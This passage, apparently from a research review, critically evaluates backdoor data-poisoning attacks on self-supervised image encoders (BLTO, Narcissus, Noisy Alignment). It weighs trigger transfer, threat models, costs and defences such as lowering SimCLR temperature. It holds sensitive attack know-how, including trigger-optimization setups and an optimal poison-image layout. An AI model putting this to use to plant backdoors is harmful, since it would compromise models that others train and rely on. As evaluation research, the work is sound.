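TTP transfers well. A generator trained against a ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, classify 81.6 per cent of ImageNet images as the attacker's class, averaged over ten target classes, with a budget of 16/255 (twice BLTO's default). Training the generator against four ResNets at once raised this to 94.4 per cent. Naseer and colleagues also found that augmenting the images improved transfer considerably, and that the method worked when the frozen network was a MoCo encoder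 trained without labels.

BLTO has most of these features. It augments the triggered images, and its restarts expose the generator to many encoders in turn. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the surrogate and the victims also share an architecture and are trained on the same images, which should make transfer even easier.

Still, a perturbation that fools one network can fail on another. A TTP generator trained against VGG19, an older design, fooled ResNet-152 only 27.2 per cent of the time. On ResNet-50s trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the success rate was below 5 per cent. So BLTO's design gives good reason to suspect that its triggers work on clean encoders, but this needs to be measured.

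### The 2025 re-evaluation

Chen and colleagues made that measurement while comparing BLTO with their own attack. They found that BLTO's trigger succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time even without backdoor training. They attribute this to strong features of the target class in the poisoned images, and therefore report both a raw success rate and one normalized to correct for the clean-encoder baseline.

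The paper gives neither the baselines nor the formula for the correction. The figures in the last column of this table are therefore inferred, on the assumption that the correction subtracts the baseline from the raw rate.

| Dataset | Victim | Raw success | Normalized success | Implied clean-encoder baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% |
| | BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% |
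| | SimSiam | 99.1% | 17.7% | 81.4% |
| | SimCLR | 98.7% | 15.6% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| | BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% |
| | SimSiam | 31.6% | 23.1% | 8.5% |
| | SimCLR | 51.0% | 33.8% | 17.2% |

The inferred CIFAR-10 baselines, 81 to 90 per cent, agree with the range that Chen and colleagues give in words, but they would also agree if Chen and colleagues had subtracted the baseline and then divided by the raw rate. That formula would hardly change the CIFAR-10 baselines, because the raw rates there are close to 100 per cent, but it would put the ImageNet-100 baselines at 24 to 41 per cent instead of 9 to 31. Subtraction alone is the simpler reading, but the ImageNet-100 baselines are less certain than the CIFAR-10 ones.

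On CIFAR-10, the poison added only 9 to 18 percentage points to BLTO's success rate. Without it, the trigger would still have succeeded more than four times in five. In the same experiments, the visible patch used by Saha and colleagues had a raw success rate of only 40 to 69 per cent on CIFAR-10. But Chen and colleagues also list success rates of 8 to 9 per cent for clean CIFAR-10 encoders, apparently with the patch, so the poison contributed far more to the patch attack than to BLTO.

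A small gain in points doesn't prove that the encoder learned no backdoor, though. With a baseline of 86 per cent, poisoning can't add more than 14 points. The trigger failed on between 10 and 19 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with clean encoders and only about 1 per cent with poisoned ones, so poisoning eliminated more than nine in ten of the failures. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a large share of the data. They give their poisoning rate as 0.5 per cent, but the roughly 2,500 images they poisoned are 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set, and five times as many as Sun and colleagues used.

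On ImageNet-100, the poison added 23 to 47 percentage points, which is most of the raw success if the subtraction is right, so BLTO looks much more like a real backdoor there. But the attack was also much weaker than first reported. Sun and colleagues measured 96 to nearly 100 per cent success for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, whereas the re-evaluation found 32 to 78 per cent. Using less poison may explain part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues used about 650 poisoned images, half as many as in the original experiments.

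### Evidence in the original paper

Sun and colleagues report success rates of about 10 per cent for unpoisoned CIFAR-10 encoders. If they used BLTO's trigger, those figures contradict the re-evaluation. But Sun and colleagues don't name the trigger, and an accurate classifier would produce the same figures on images without one.

The 90.88 per cent reported for an unpoisoned MoCo encoder is close to the implied baseline of 86.0 per cent for MoCo v2, but it is probably a copying error and shouldn't count as evidence.

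The temperature experiment is better evidence for the backdoor explanation. When Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR victims on poisoned CIFAR-10 data at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, the attack succeeded only 10.2 and 12.2 per cent of the time, although clean accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent. Poison that links a trigger with trucks should not make the trigger less effective, so a clean encoder trained in the same way would presumably have been just as hard to fool, and its baseline would be far below 83 per cent. If these figures are correct, BLTO's trigger cannot be an adversarial example that fools every CIFAR-10 encoder. They may not be, because the paper also gives a temperature of 0.2 for an experiment in which the attack worked well.

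BLTO's success against BYOL also rose with the poisoning rate, which suggests that poisoning has some effect. But the trigger could still have a high success rate without poisoning, which poisoning then raises further.

Other results fit the adversarial explanation better. The attack still succeeded 81.1 per cent of the time after distillation, even though the new encoder never trained on a triggered image. Saha and colleagues had found that distillation worked well against their patch. If BLTO's trigger works on clean encoders anyway, that would easily explain why it survived distillation, and 81 per cent is close to the baselines implied by the re-evaluation. But the new encoder copied the embeddings of a poisoned encoder, and ordinary photographs may contain enough trigger-like detail to pass on part of the backdoor. Repeating the distillation from a clean encoder would show which explanation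 is right.

The trigger's appearance is just as ambiguous. Sun and colleagues noticed tentacle-like shapes in a trigger whose target class was nautilus, and interpreted them as echoing the content of the original image. But nautiluses have tentacles, so if the generator draws tentacles on pictures of other things, any encoder that recognizes nautiluses might respond to them, poisoned or not.

Removing the inner loop lowered success by 19 to 67 points, which shows that the loop produces a better trigger. But every victim in this ablation trained on poisoned images, so it doesn't show whether the poisoning matters. The improved trigger could be a better backdoor or a better adversarial example. Training the surrogate may have improved it simply by exposing the generator to more varied encoders, much as training against four ResNets improved TTP.

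### Can the two studies be reconciled?

Besides the amount of poison, the studies differ in how they trained and tested the victim encoders. In their re-evaluation, Chen and colleagues included blur in the victims' augmentations, trained for 300 epochs and used a linear classifier. The default victim in the original experiments used no blur and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The encoders' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70 to 83 per cent in the re-evaluation and 90 to 91 per cent in the original.

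Low accuracy is not a promising explanation for the high baselines, because the more accurate encoders in the re-evaluation tended to have higher baselines. On ImageNet-100, the implied baseline rises steadily with accuracy, from 8.5 per cent for SimSiam (accuracy 65.7 per cent) to 30.5 per cent for BYOL (72.1 per cent). On CIFAR-10, the two most accurate encoders have the two highest baselines. This makes sense if the trigger contains features of the target class, since an encoder that recognizes trucks more reliably may also respond more to a faint imitation of one. However, four training methods are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of the method.

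A third group has since tested BLTO. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* reports success rates on CIFAR-10 between 90.8 per cent for SimCLR and 92.8 per cent for BYOL, with 1 per cent of the data poisoned and 600 epochs of training. On ImageNet-100, success was about 10 points lower and fluctuated considerably during training. These results are closer to the original paper's than to the re-evaluation's lower ImageNet-100 figures. But the third group compared them with random guessing, not with the same trigger on a clean encoder, so the results confirm that the attack works but don't show whether it works because the encoder was poisoned.

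The cause also matters for that paper's proposal. A dataset's owner would add triggered images to the dataset, query a suspect model with and without the trigger, and treat a large difference in its responses as evidence that the developer had used the dataset. If BLTO's trigger works on clean encoders, a model whose developer never used the dataset could also show a large difference.

Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation.

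### Narcissus, an optimized trigger for labelled data

The same question arises for other optimized triggers. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, describe an attack on ordinary classifiers for which the attacker needs training images from only the target class. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on public images of other things, trains it briefly on the target class, and then looks for one fixed noise pattern $\delta$ that solves

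$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ holds the images of the target class $t$, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}$ is its classification loss. If the target is bird, the noise makes the surrogate more confident that pictures of birds show birds. Zeng and colleagues describe the noise as pointing towards the inside of the class. They added it to 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with a budget of 16/255, and tripled its strength at test time. The attack succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time.

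A pattern that makes birds more bird-like might well make a frog look like a bird to a clean classifier. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44 per cent for a clean classifier but, like Sun and colleagues, they don't say which trigger they used. This classifier mislabels 4.41 per cent of test images. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 0.49 per cent of untriggered non-bird images as birds, which is close to the reported success rate.

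*Wicked Oddities* (2024), a paper on choosing which images to poison, contains better evidence. When the attacker put the Narcissus trigger on 25 easily recognized images instead of random ones, the attack succeeded only 13.1 per cent of the time, averaged over three runs. If the trigger could fool clean classifiers by itself, it should have succeeded whichever images the attacker poisoned, so most of Narcissus's usual success must come from the poison.

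One likely reason COMBAT's trigger worked so well on clean classifiers before the penalty is that COMBAT trains its generator to move images of other classes into the target class. BLTO does the same. The Narcissus attacker optimizes the noise only on images already in the target class, without testing whether it can move a frog into the bird class. If this explanation is right, BLTO should have a higher clean baseline than Narcissus.

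Sun and colleagues tried Narcissus on contrastive victims but didn't test the trigger on clean encoders, so its moderate success against SimCLR and BYOL could reflect either poisoning or transfer. Its failure against SimSiam shows that an optimized trigger with four times BLTO's budget doesn't fool every encoder. Its 3.48 per cent success rate there is below the 10 per cent reported for unpoisoned SimSiam, so either the trigger pushed images towards some other class or the count left out images already in the target class.

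### A control that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would use one finished generator and train two encoders that differ only in the poison. Both would start from the same random weights and see the same photographs in the same order, with the same augmentations, but only one would see the 500 reference trucks with triggers added. The researcher would then fit the same kind of classifier to each encoder, using the same clean labelled images, and test both systems on triggered images from the other nine classes.

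Call the success rate $P$ for the poisoned encoder and $C$ for the clean one. The difference $P-C$ is the poison's contribution in percentage points, and

$$\frac{P-C}{1-C}$$

is the share of would-be failures that the poison turned into successes. For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the re-evaluation's figures imply 13 points and 94 per cent, respectively. The first number makes the poison look almost irrelevant and the second makes it look decisive, so a paper should give $P$ and $C$ themselves.

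Chance affects each training run, so one pair of encoders isn't enough. The original paper's two BYOL figures for what seems to be the same experiment differ by 2.4 points. If that gap is typical, about five pairs with different random seeds should be enough to detect a contribution of 9 to 18 points.

The generator's training also needs to be repeated, because one run may produce a trigger that any encoder represents as a truck, while another may produce one that works only after poisoning. This variation could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, and attacking more victims with a single generator would not reveal it.

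Measuring the baseline takes little work. Sun and colleagues had already trained unpoisoned encoders on all three datasets, so they only needed to add BLTO's trigger to the test images and run them through those encoders.

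## What must the attacker know, and what happens when a guess is wrong?

A BLTO attacker has to finish the poisoned images before the victim starts training, so the surrogate's training method, architecture, augmentations and data are all guesses about what the victim will choose. Sun and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows none of these things, but in their main experiments most of the guesses match the victim's choices.

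### The threat model and the experiments

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can supply a small share of the victim's training images and collect pictures of the target class from public sources. The attacker can't interfere with the training and doesn't know how the victim does it. The table compares this threat model with the default setup.

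| | Threat model | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Unknown | SimSiam surrogate; SimSiam, BYOL or SimCLR victim |
| Architecture | Unknown | Same ResNet for surrogate and victim |
| Augmentations | Unknown | The surrogate has all of the victim's, plus blur |
| Training data | Unknown | Surrogate and victim train on the same photographs |
| Reference images | From a public source | From the victim's own training set |

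The overlap in data is the most generous of these conditions, since an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's data couldn't arrange it.

Sun and colleagues also ran separate experiments in which some of the attacker's guesses are wrong. Several of these use victims trained with SimCLR, so the training method also differs from the surrogate's. None of them combines an unfamiliar architecture with unfamiliar data.

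### What the attacker needs in hand

An attacker using BLTO must choose a target class in advance and have several hundred images of it. The attacker also needs a larger collection of ordinary images for the surrogate, a plausible set of augmentations, and a way to poison about 1 per cent of the victim's data.

The attacker must choose the target class before optimizing the trigger generator, because the attacker optimizes it for that class alone. The downstream classifier must also have a label for that class. If the target class is "truck" and the classifier has no truck label, no output counts as a success.

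Sun and colleagues call the reference images unlabelled, but the attacker has to know that they show trucks, which amounts to having labels for them. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* states this assumption explicitly. An image search would probably turn up enough trucks, but finding 1,300 different photographs of a nautilus, the target class on ImageNet-100, would take more work.

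It's unclear how few reference images BLTO needs. In Sun and colleagues' setup, each reference image becomes one poisoned image, so their test of lower poisoning rates doesn't separate the effect of fewer reference images from that of fewer poisoned images. Chen and colleagues varied the number of reference images for their own attack, which puts a triggered picture and a reference image side by side in one image. Success on CIFAR-10 levelled off at around 1,000 reference images. BLTO may need a different number, because its reference images also serve as the generator's targets during optimization.

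Sun and colleagues didn't test reference images from another source. Truck photos from an image search would differ from CIFAR-10's in framing, sharpness and compression, and the generator might learn to reproduce some of those traits.

The experiments also let the attacker replace images, whereas a real attacker can usually only add them. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, replacement leaves the victim with almost no clean images of apples or nautiluses, respectively. Uploading 1,300 triggered nautilus images to the web would not remove the clean ones already there. CIFAR-10 is more realistic in this respect because 4,500 clean truck images remain.

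The poisoning rate is harder to meet as datasets grow. A rate of 1 per cent means 500 images in CIFAR-10, but ten million in a set of a billion scraped photographs. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning one millionth of the data was enough, but that attack was on image-text training, where the attacker can also write the captions. Sun and colleagues ran no web-scale experiment, so their results don't show whether BLTO needs a fixed share of the whole dataset, a fixed share of the target class, or just enough poisoned images for the encoder to learn from.

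### An attacker with less to work with

*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) describes an attack that requires much less of the attacker. The attacker adds the same faint, repeating grid to pictures of the target class, poisoning 0.2 per cent of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in most of the paper's tests.

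The paper's abstract describes an attacker with no knowledge of the victim's pipeline. Under the threat model in the body, however, the attacker knows the classification task and the details of the training algorithm, but not the architecture or any of the training data. The attacker also has to find pictures of the target class to put the grid on.

More importantly, the victims use semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. When the model is confident about an unlabelled image, it trains on its own prediction as the label. Once it classifies a poisoned truck as a truck, it trains on the grid together with the label "truck", much as it would in a poisoned labelled dataset. A contrastive encoder never gets such a label, so the 0.2 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much poison BLTO needs.

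The same paper shows how much an attack can depend on a single assumption about what the attacker knows. DeHiB, an older attack on semi-supervised learning, succeeded between 11 and 36 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the victim's labelled images, but only about 1 per cent of the time when the attacker did not.

### A different training method or architecture

Sun and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with two other surrogates. Each row of the table is a surrogate, and each column a victim.

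| Surrogate | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |
| BYOL | 71.95% | 76.40% | 74.08% |
| SimCLR | 91.45% | 78.58% | 87.62% |

Matching the surrogate to the victim's method gives the best result only for SimCLR victims, and by only 0.2 points. The BYOL surrogate is the worst choice even against BYOL victims, and the SimCLR surrogate beats the SimSiam one against SimSiam victims. These results count against the ablation's suggestion that simulated training helps most when the victim uses the surrogate's method.

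The attacker's choice of surrogate still matters, since the attack success rate is 10 to 19 points lower with BYOL than with SimSiam. Sun and colleagues don't explain why. BYOL may suit the alternating updates less well, or the one generator trained with it may have turned out badly. Its 72 to 76 per cent is still far above the rates they measured for the patch and CTRL on the same dataset.

Changing the architecture made less difference. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and SimCLR victims on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 86.8 to 93.4 per cent across eight convolutional networks, including small ones designed for phones. The lowest and highest rates came from two closely related designs, RegNetY and RegNetX respectively, so much of that range may be due to chance.

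The harder test was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate instead of sliding small filters across it as a ResNet does. On ImageNet-100, a trigger optimized with a ResNet-34 succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time against a transformer, compared with 96.5 per cent against another ResNet-34. A trigger that also works on unpoisoned encoders would transfer in this way too, so these results don't prove that the backdoor itself transfers.

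All of these victims learn by matching two views of an image. Sun and colleagues didn't test masked-image training, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. It doesn't match views, so it lacks the step that links the trigger with the truck. The patch attack nearly failed against jigsaw and rotation training, which suggests that masked-image training would also resist BLTO, unless the trigger works without any poison. Sun and colleagues also didn't test DINO-style training, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output for a different crop of the same image. This still matches views, so BLTO has a better chance of working there.

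### Unfamiliar augmentations

The attacker's guess about the victim's augmentations is the least tested. Sun and colleagues' only experiment on it adds blur to the victim's training, but the surrogate had already trained with blur. They never test a victim that uses an augmentation the surrogate lacks.

Such augmentations are common. The semi-supervised methods that Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked mask parts of each image and apply random combinations of changes from a long list. Small triggers failed against these methods, so the grid repeats across the whole image. BLTO's trigger also covers the whole image, so it should still work when part of it is masked.

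Augmentations that resemble the trigger could weaken the attack more than others. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) argues that existing faint triggers are weak because they overlap with the changes that augmentation makes. A view-matching encoder learns to ignore those changes, so it would also learn to ignore a trigger that looked like one of them. BLTO's surrogate penalizes such a trigger only for the augmentations it includes, so an attacker who leaves one out won't see the problem during optimization.

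### Unfamiliar data

To test a wrong guess about the data, Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR victims on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the attacker poisoned only CIFAR-10 images. Poisoned images always made up 1 per cent of the whole mixture. The last column is calculated from these proportions, assuming CIFAR-10's ten classes were equally common before poisoning.

| CIFAR-10's share of the data | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Share of CIFAR-10 trucks with triggers |
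|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.10% | 91.27% | 10% |
| 50% | 89.56% | 96.87% | 20% |
| 25% | 78.19% | 95.73% | 40% |
| 1% | 71.77% | 99.42% | All |

Success is higher in every mixture than on pure CIFAR-10, but this doesn't establish that the attacker has no need to know the victim's data. As CIFAR-10's share shrinks, the data becomes less familiar to the attacker, and the same amount of poison also makes up more of the truck class. At 1 per cent, the poison is the entire CIFAR-10 share, so every CIFAR-10 image the victim trains on is a triggered truck. (CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, but CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickups.) The higher share of triggered trucks could raise success on its own, much as the lack of clean apples probably helped CTRL on CIFAR-100. Keeping that share constant would isolate the effect of the unfamiliar data.

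The shift between the two datasets is also mild, because both consist of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of single objects from the same large collection. Scraped images are far more varied, and their subjects are far less evenly distributed.

The mixtures do show that BLTO can work whether or not the victim has clean images of the target class, which isn't true of some other attacks. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, CorruptEncoder and a related attack, PoisonedEncoder, did no better than chance when CIFAR-10's clean trucks were in the training data, while BLTO succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the same tests. The paper's explanation is that CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder rely on the target class being absent, and that clean trucks interfere with the link.

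The attacker must also guess what the encoder will be used for. Sun and colleagues trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10, then used them to build classifiers for STL-10, another set of photographs. The attack's success rate was 94.7 per cent for SimCLR, 96.2 for BYOL and 87.6 for SimSiam, each slightly higher than on CIFAR-10. They describe the two datasets as not overlapping, which is true of the photographs but not of the classes. Nine of STL-10's ten classes, including truck, are also in CIFAR-10, so the attacker's guess about the target class was still right.

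The watermarking study also fine-tuned poisoned encoders on new tasks. It measured how much higher the average cosine similarity between a model's class probabilities was for triggered images than for clean ones. For BLTO, the difference was 0.14 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10, 0.17 to 0.38 after fine-tuning on STL-10, and 0.26 to 0.43 after fine-tuning on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The trigger's influence therefore survives fine-tuning on clean images. However, this measure doesn't show which class the triggered images end up in, and ImageNette includes garbage trucks.

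### SimCLR's temperature

Most training settings hardly affect the attack. When Sun and colleagues halved or doubled a SimCLR victim's batch size or learning rate, the attack's success rate stayed between 89.4 and 92.5 per cent. The temperature, which sets how sharply SimCLR distinguishes near embeddings from far ones, affects it much more.

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
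| 0.1 | 90.38% | 10.18% |
| 0.2 | 89.97% | 12.22% |
| 0.5 | 90.07% | 26.81% |
| 0.8 | 90.14% | 81.92% |

At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, the attack does about as well as chance. The temperature results are very hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because none of them reaches the 91.27 per cent that Sun and colleagues report for SimCLR in their main results. Their batch-size and learning-rate tables each mark a default column with that figure, but the temperature table has no such column.

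The table also conflicts with the 800-epoch SimCLR experiment, where BLTO worked well although the appendix gives the temperature as 0.2. The MoCo result conflicts with the table too, since MoCo's loss also has a temperature and the reported success rate is 96.84 per cent for victims trained at 0.1. This second conflict carries less weight because the MoCo table appears to contain copying errors.

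The setting in earlier work doesn't resolve the problem either. The CTRL experiments used a temperature of 0.5 for SimCLR, and Sun and colleagues based their SimCLR code on CTRL's. If Sun and colleagues kept 0.5, their main result should have been about 27 per cent. The training commands that Li and colleagues published with CTRL's code set the learning rate and the number of epochs but not the temperature. Anyone who runs them gets whatever temperature is in the code, and could easily report the wrong one.

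The columns may be in reverse order, but then success at 0.2 would be 26.81 per cent, which still doesn't fit the main result. A temperature above 0.8 would fit that result, but not the 0.2 in the appendix. The two experiments might also have used different versions of the loss, in which case their temperature values would not be comparable.

The main result is more trustworthy than the table. Two other groups also measured success rates above 90 per cent against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, although in Chen and colleagues' tests the trigger would apparently have done well without poisoning. So BLTO works at some ordinary SimCLR setting. Four training runs with Sun and colleagues' published code could show whether it fails at low temperatures, which is a separate question.

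There is a good theoretical reason to expect at least the direction of the trend. Write $s_k$ for the similarity between view $i$ and another view $k$ in the batch. For every view $k$ of a different image, the derivative of SimCLR's loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{i,j}}{\partial s_k}=\frac{p_k}{\tau},\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(s_m/\tau)},$$

and for the matching view $j$ it is $(p_j-1)/\tau$. The weights $p$ add up to 1, so the pull towards the matching view always equals the sum of the pushes away from all the others. Temperature doesn't change that balance. It changes which images the encoder pushes away from view $i$.

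In a batch of 512 images, five of them poisoned trucks, training pushes each view of a poisoned truck away from eight views of the other poisoned trucks and 1,014 clean views. If its similarity is 0.8 to each of the eight poisoned views and 0 to the clean ones, the poisoned views receive 96 per cent of the total push at a temperature of 0.1, 30 per cent at 0.2, about 4 per cent at 0.5 and about 2 per cent at 0.8. At a low temperature, training therefore works mainly on telling the poisoned trucks apart, which should weaken the trigger they share.

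However, the calculation doesn't match the pattern in the table. The push drops mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, but success rises mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold could explain this, since a triggered cat counts as a failure until its embedding has more truck neighbours than cat neighbours. The mismatch could equally be another sign that something is wrong with the table.

The surrogate may also be part of the reason. SimSiam's loss has no temperature and no term that explicitly pushes different images apart, so the generator is never trained to produce a trigger that withstands this kind of pressure. BYOL has no temperature either, so any such weakness would protect only victims who use SimCLR, MoCo or a similar method.

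Going by the low-temperature figures, training those victims at 0.1 would reduce the attack to chance with no loss of clean accuracy. None of the three backdoor-removal methods that Sun and colleagues tried came close to that. But lowering the temperature would defend only against this particular trigger. They tested only the generator trained with SimSiam against victims at several temperatures. They also trained one with a SimCLR surrogate, but did not state its temperature.

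## What does the optimization cost, and do simpler methods match it?

An attacker who guesses wrong about the victim's training must rerun BLTO's optimization to correct the mistake, so run time matters. Sun and colleagues don't report it, but the computation steps can be counted from their algorithm.

### Counting the passes

A run has $N$ rounds, each with $K$ encoder steps and $J$ generator steps, so it takes $N\times(K+J)$ steps. For each image, an encoder step needs one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate for each of the two views. A generator step needs one forward pass through the generator, two forward passes through the surrogate (one for the triggered image and one for the reference truck), and one backward pass through both networks.

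As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Half of that goes on the weights' own gradients and half on carrying the gradient back to earlier layers. If $F$ is the cost of encoding one view, $G$ the cost of running the generator on one image and $B$ the batch size, the total is roughly

$$N\,B\,\big[\,6KF+J\,(3F+3G)\,\big].$$

The 6 comes from two views with one forward and one backward pass each. A generator step computes no gradients for the surrogate's weights, so the triggered view takes only $2F$, and the truck view takes $F$ because it has no backward pass. This is about half the encoder work of an encoder step, plus the generator's own passes. Adding fresh triggers to the 500 reference trucks in each round takes $500\,G$, about as much compute as running the generator forward on a single batch.

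Sun and colleagues give the batch size, 512, but not $N$, $K$, $J$ or how often they restart the surrogate. These settings could change the total a lot. In He and colleagues' Contrastive Poisoning, for example, the sample-wise version took 120,000 steps and the class-wise version took 8,000.

Once the attacker has trained the generator, poisoning each image takes only one forward pass, but a different target class requires another full training run.

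### Timings from related attacks

The closest measurements are for availability attacks, which ruin the model and include Contrastive Poisoning. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) timed five such attacks on CIFAR-sized data with a single NVIDIA 3090 gaming card. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) timed six on CIFAR-10 with NVIDIA A100 data-centre hardware.

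| Attack | How the surrogate learns | Wang and colleagues, 3090 | Liu and colleagues, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning | Contrastive | 48 h (SimCLR) | 39.4 h (BYOL) |
| Transferable Poisoning (TP) | Contrastive and supervised in turn | 16 h | 15.6 h |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) | Contrastive | 8.5 h (MoCo) | 2.2 h (SimCLR) |
| Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE) | Supervised, strong augmentations | 2.7 h | – |
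| Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP) | Supervised, strong augmentations | 2.2 h | 1.5 h |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | Supervised | – | 0.6 h |
| Error-minimizing noise | Supervised | – | 0.2 h |

Contrastive Poisoning is the slowest in both studies. (Wang and colleagues swap two of the speed-ups in their text: by their own table, AUE is about 6 times faster than TP and 18 times faster than Contrastive Poisoning.)

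Contrastive surrogates are slow mainly because they need many passes through the data. To test the attacks, Wang and colleagues trained contrastive victims for 1,000 passes and supervised victims for 200. Contrastive training also encodes two views of every image, so the total encoder work is about ten times as much. Contrastive methods use large batches too, typically at least 512 images, and the GPU has to store intermediate results for both views of each image. The number of passes can outweigh these other factors. TP trains on two objectives instead of one, yet it takes well under half as long as Contrastive Poisoning because Liu and colleagues run it for fewer passes.

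AUE's settings and running time give a rough estimate of how long BLTO takes. In 2.7 hours, AUE made 23,460 updates to its classifier and 117,300 updates to the noise, each on 128 images, so the 3090 processed about 1,850 images a second. If a BLTO surrogate trained for 800 passes through CIFAR-10, as one of Sun and colleagues' victims did, it would process 80 million views, which would take 12 hours at that speed. The generator steps might take about as long again, depending on $J$ and the generator's size. A whole run on CIFAR-10 would then take about a day on one 3090, whereas the exact hypergradient would need several full training runs for a single generator update.

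ImageNet-100 needs more compute because it has more than twice as many images, each with 49 times as many pixels. Even the supervised AUE took about 12 hours there on a faster card, and a contrastive surrogate would take much longer.

The comparison with availability attacks is only rough because those attacks optimize noise for all 50,000 images, while BLTO optimizes one generator and poisons 500. They can't be scaled down to match because, like Contrastive Poisoning, they need to poison nearly all of the data. When Wang and colleagues applied AUE to all of CIFAR-10, a SimCLR victim's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 52.4 per cent, but when a fifth of the images were left clean, it fell only to 79.7 per cent.

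### A cheaper surrogate

AUE and AAP are fast because they replace the contrastive surrogate with an ordinary classifier trained on contrastive-style augmentations. Wang and colleagues found that as such a classifier's loss fell, the InfoNCE loss computed on the same network fell too, so the classifier was apparently learning some of what it would have learned from contrastive training. Of these augmentations, greyscale conversion mattered most for AUE. Strengthening it alone reduced the SimCLR victim's accuracy to 58.7 per cent, while strengthening cropping alone left it at 88.7 per cent.

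BLTO's attacker could try the same shortcut, given labels for the surrogate's data, but there is reason to doubt that it would work. Wang and colleagues usually fitted the victim's final linear classifier on poisoned images. When they used clean images instead, AUE and AAP did much less harm, while Contrastive Poisoning and TUE did about as much as before. Noise from a supervised surrogate therefore seems to damage the encoder less and to do part of its harm through the final classifier. BLTO's attacker can't rely on harming the classifier this way, because BLTO's victims fit their classifiers on clean images.

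The other reason is that the results may not replicate. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report that AUE cut a SimCLR victim's accuracy from 63.9 to 13.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues measured 61.1 per cent with AUE on the same dataset, only 2.4 points below their clean accuracy of 63.5.

### Poison by cut and paste

Some attacks need no surrogate because they rely on random crops to separate the trigger from the target object. The attacker works out the image layout using geometry instead of training.

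CorruptEncoder places the target object at one edge of the background and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues' attack, replaces the background with a second complete picture. To make the encoder treat pandas with a trigger as trucks, the attacker pastes the trigger onto a picture of a panda and puts a picture of a truck beside it. When one crop shows the triggered panda and the other shows the truck, alignment makes their representations more similar. The encoder learns to connect the trigger with trucks and also to ignore the panda.

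Chen and colleagues choose the layout to make this pairing as likely as possible. For two square crops of side $s$, they maximize

$$p=\frac{1}{S-e}\int_{e}^{S}p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,p_3(s)\,ds,$$

where $e$ is the side of the trigger and $S$ the largest crop size. $p_1$ is the probability that the first crop lies inside the triggered picture and contains the whole trigger, and $p_2$ is the probability that the second lies inside the reference picture. $p_3$ is the probability that the crops don't overlap, since an encoder could match overlapping crops by what they share and learn nothing about the trigger. The integral averages over crop sizes.

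The best layout puts the two pictures next to each other, with the trigger in the centre of its picture, on a canvas as high as one picture and twice as wide. For pictures of side $r$ and a trigger of side $e$, the reference picture starts at $(0,0)$, the triggered one at $(r,0)$, and the trigger at $\big(r+\tfrac{r-e}{2},\tfrac{r-e}{2}\big)$.

For example, if the pictures are 200 pixels across, with a central 50-pixel trigger and 150-pixel crops, every crop that fits inside the triggered picture contains the whole trigger. Almost all of those crops would cut off a trigger in the corner. A random crop has a one-in-five chance of fitting inside the triggered picture and the same chance of fitting inside the reference picture. A pair of crops therefore has a 4 per cent chance of capturing the triggered picture first and the reference picture second, or 8 per cent counting either order. A 50-pixel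 gap between the pictures would lower the 4 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and 50 pixels of extra height would lower it to 1 per cent, because both add positions where a crop fits inside neither picture. At 8 per cent, each composite would supply about 24 useful pairs over the 300 epochs for which Chen and colleagues trained. Crops wider than 200 pixels contribute none because they fit inside neither picture.

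For each poisoned image, the attacker randomly places the truck on the left, on the right, above or below. Always using the same layout gave higher success in Chen and colleagues' tests, but they preferred the random version as more general. They found that using more than about 200 different pictures for the triggered half brought little improvement on CIFAR-10.
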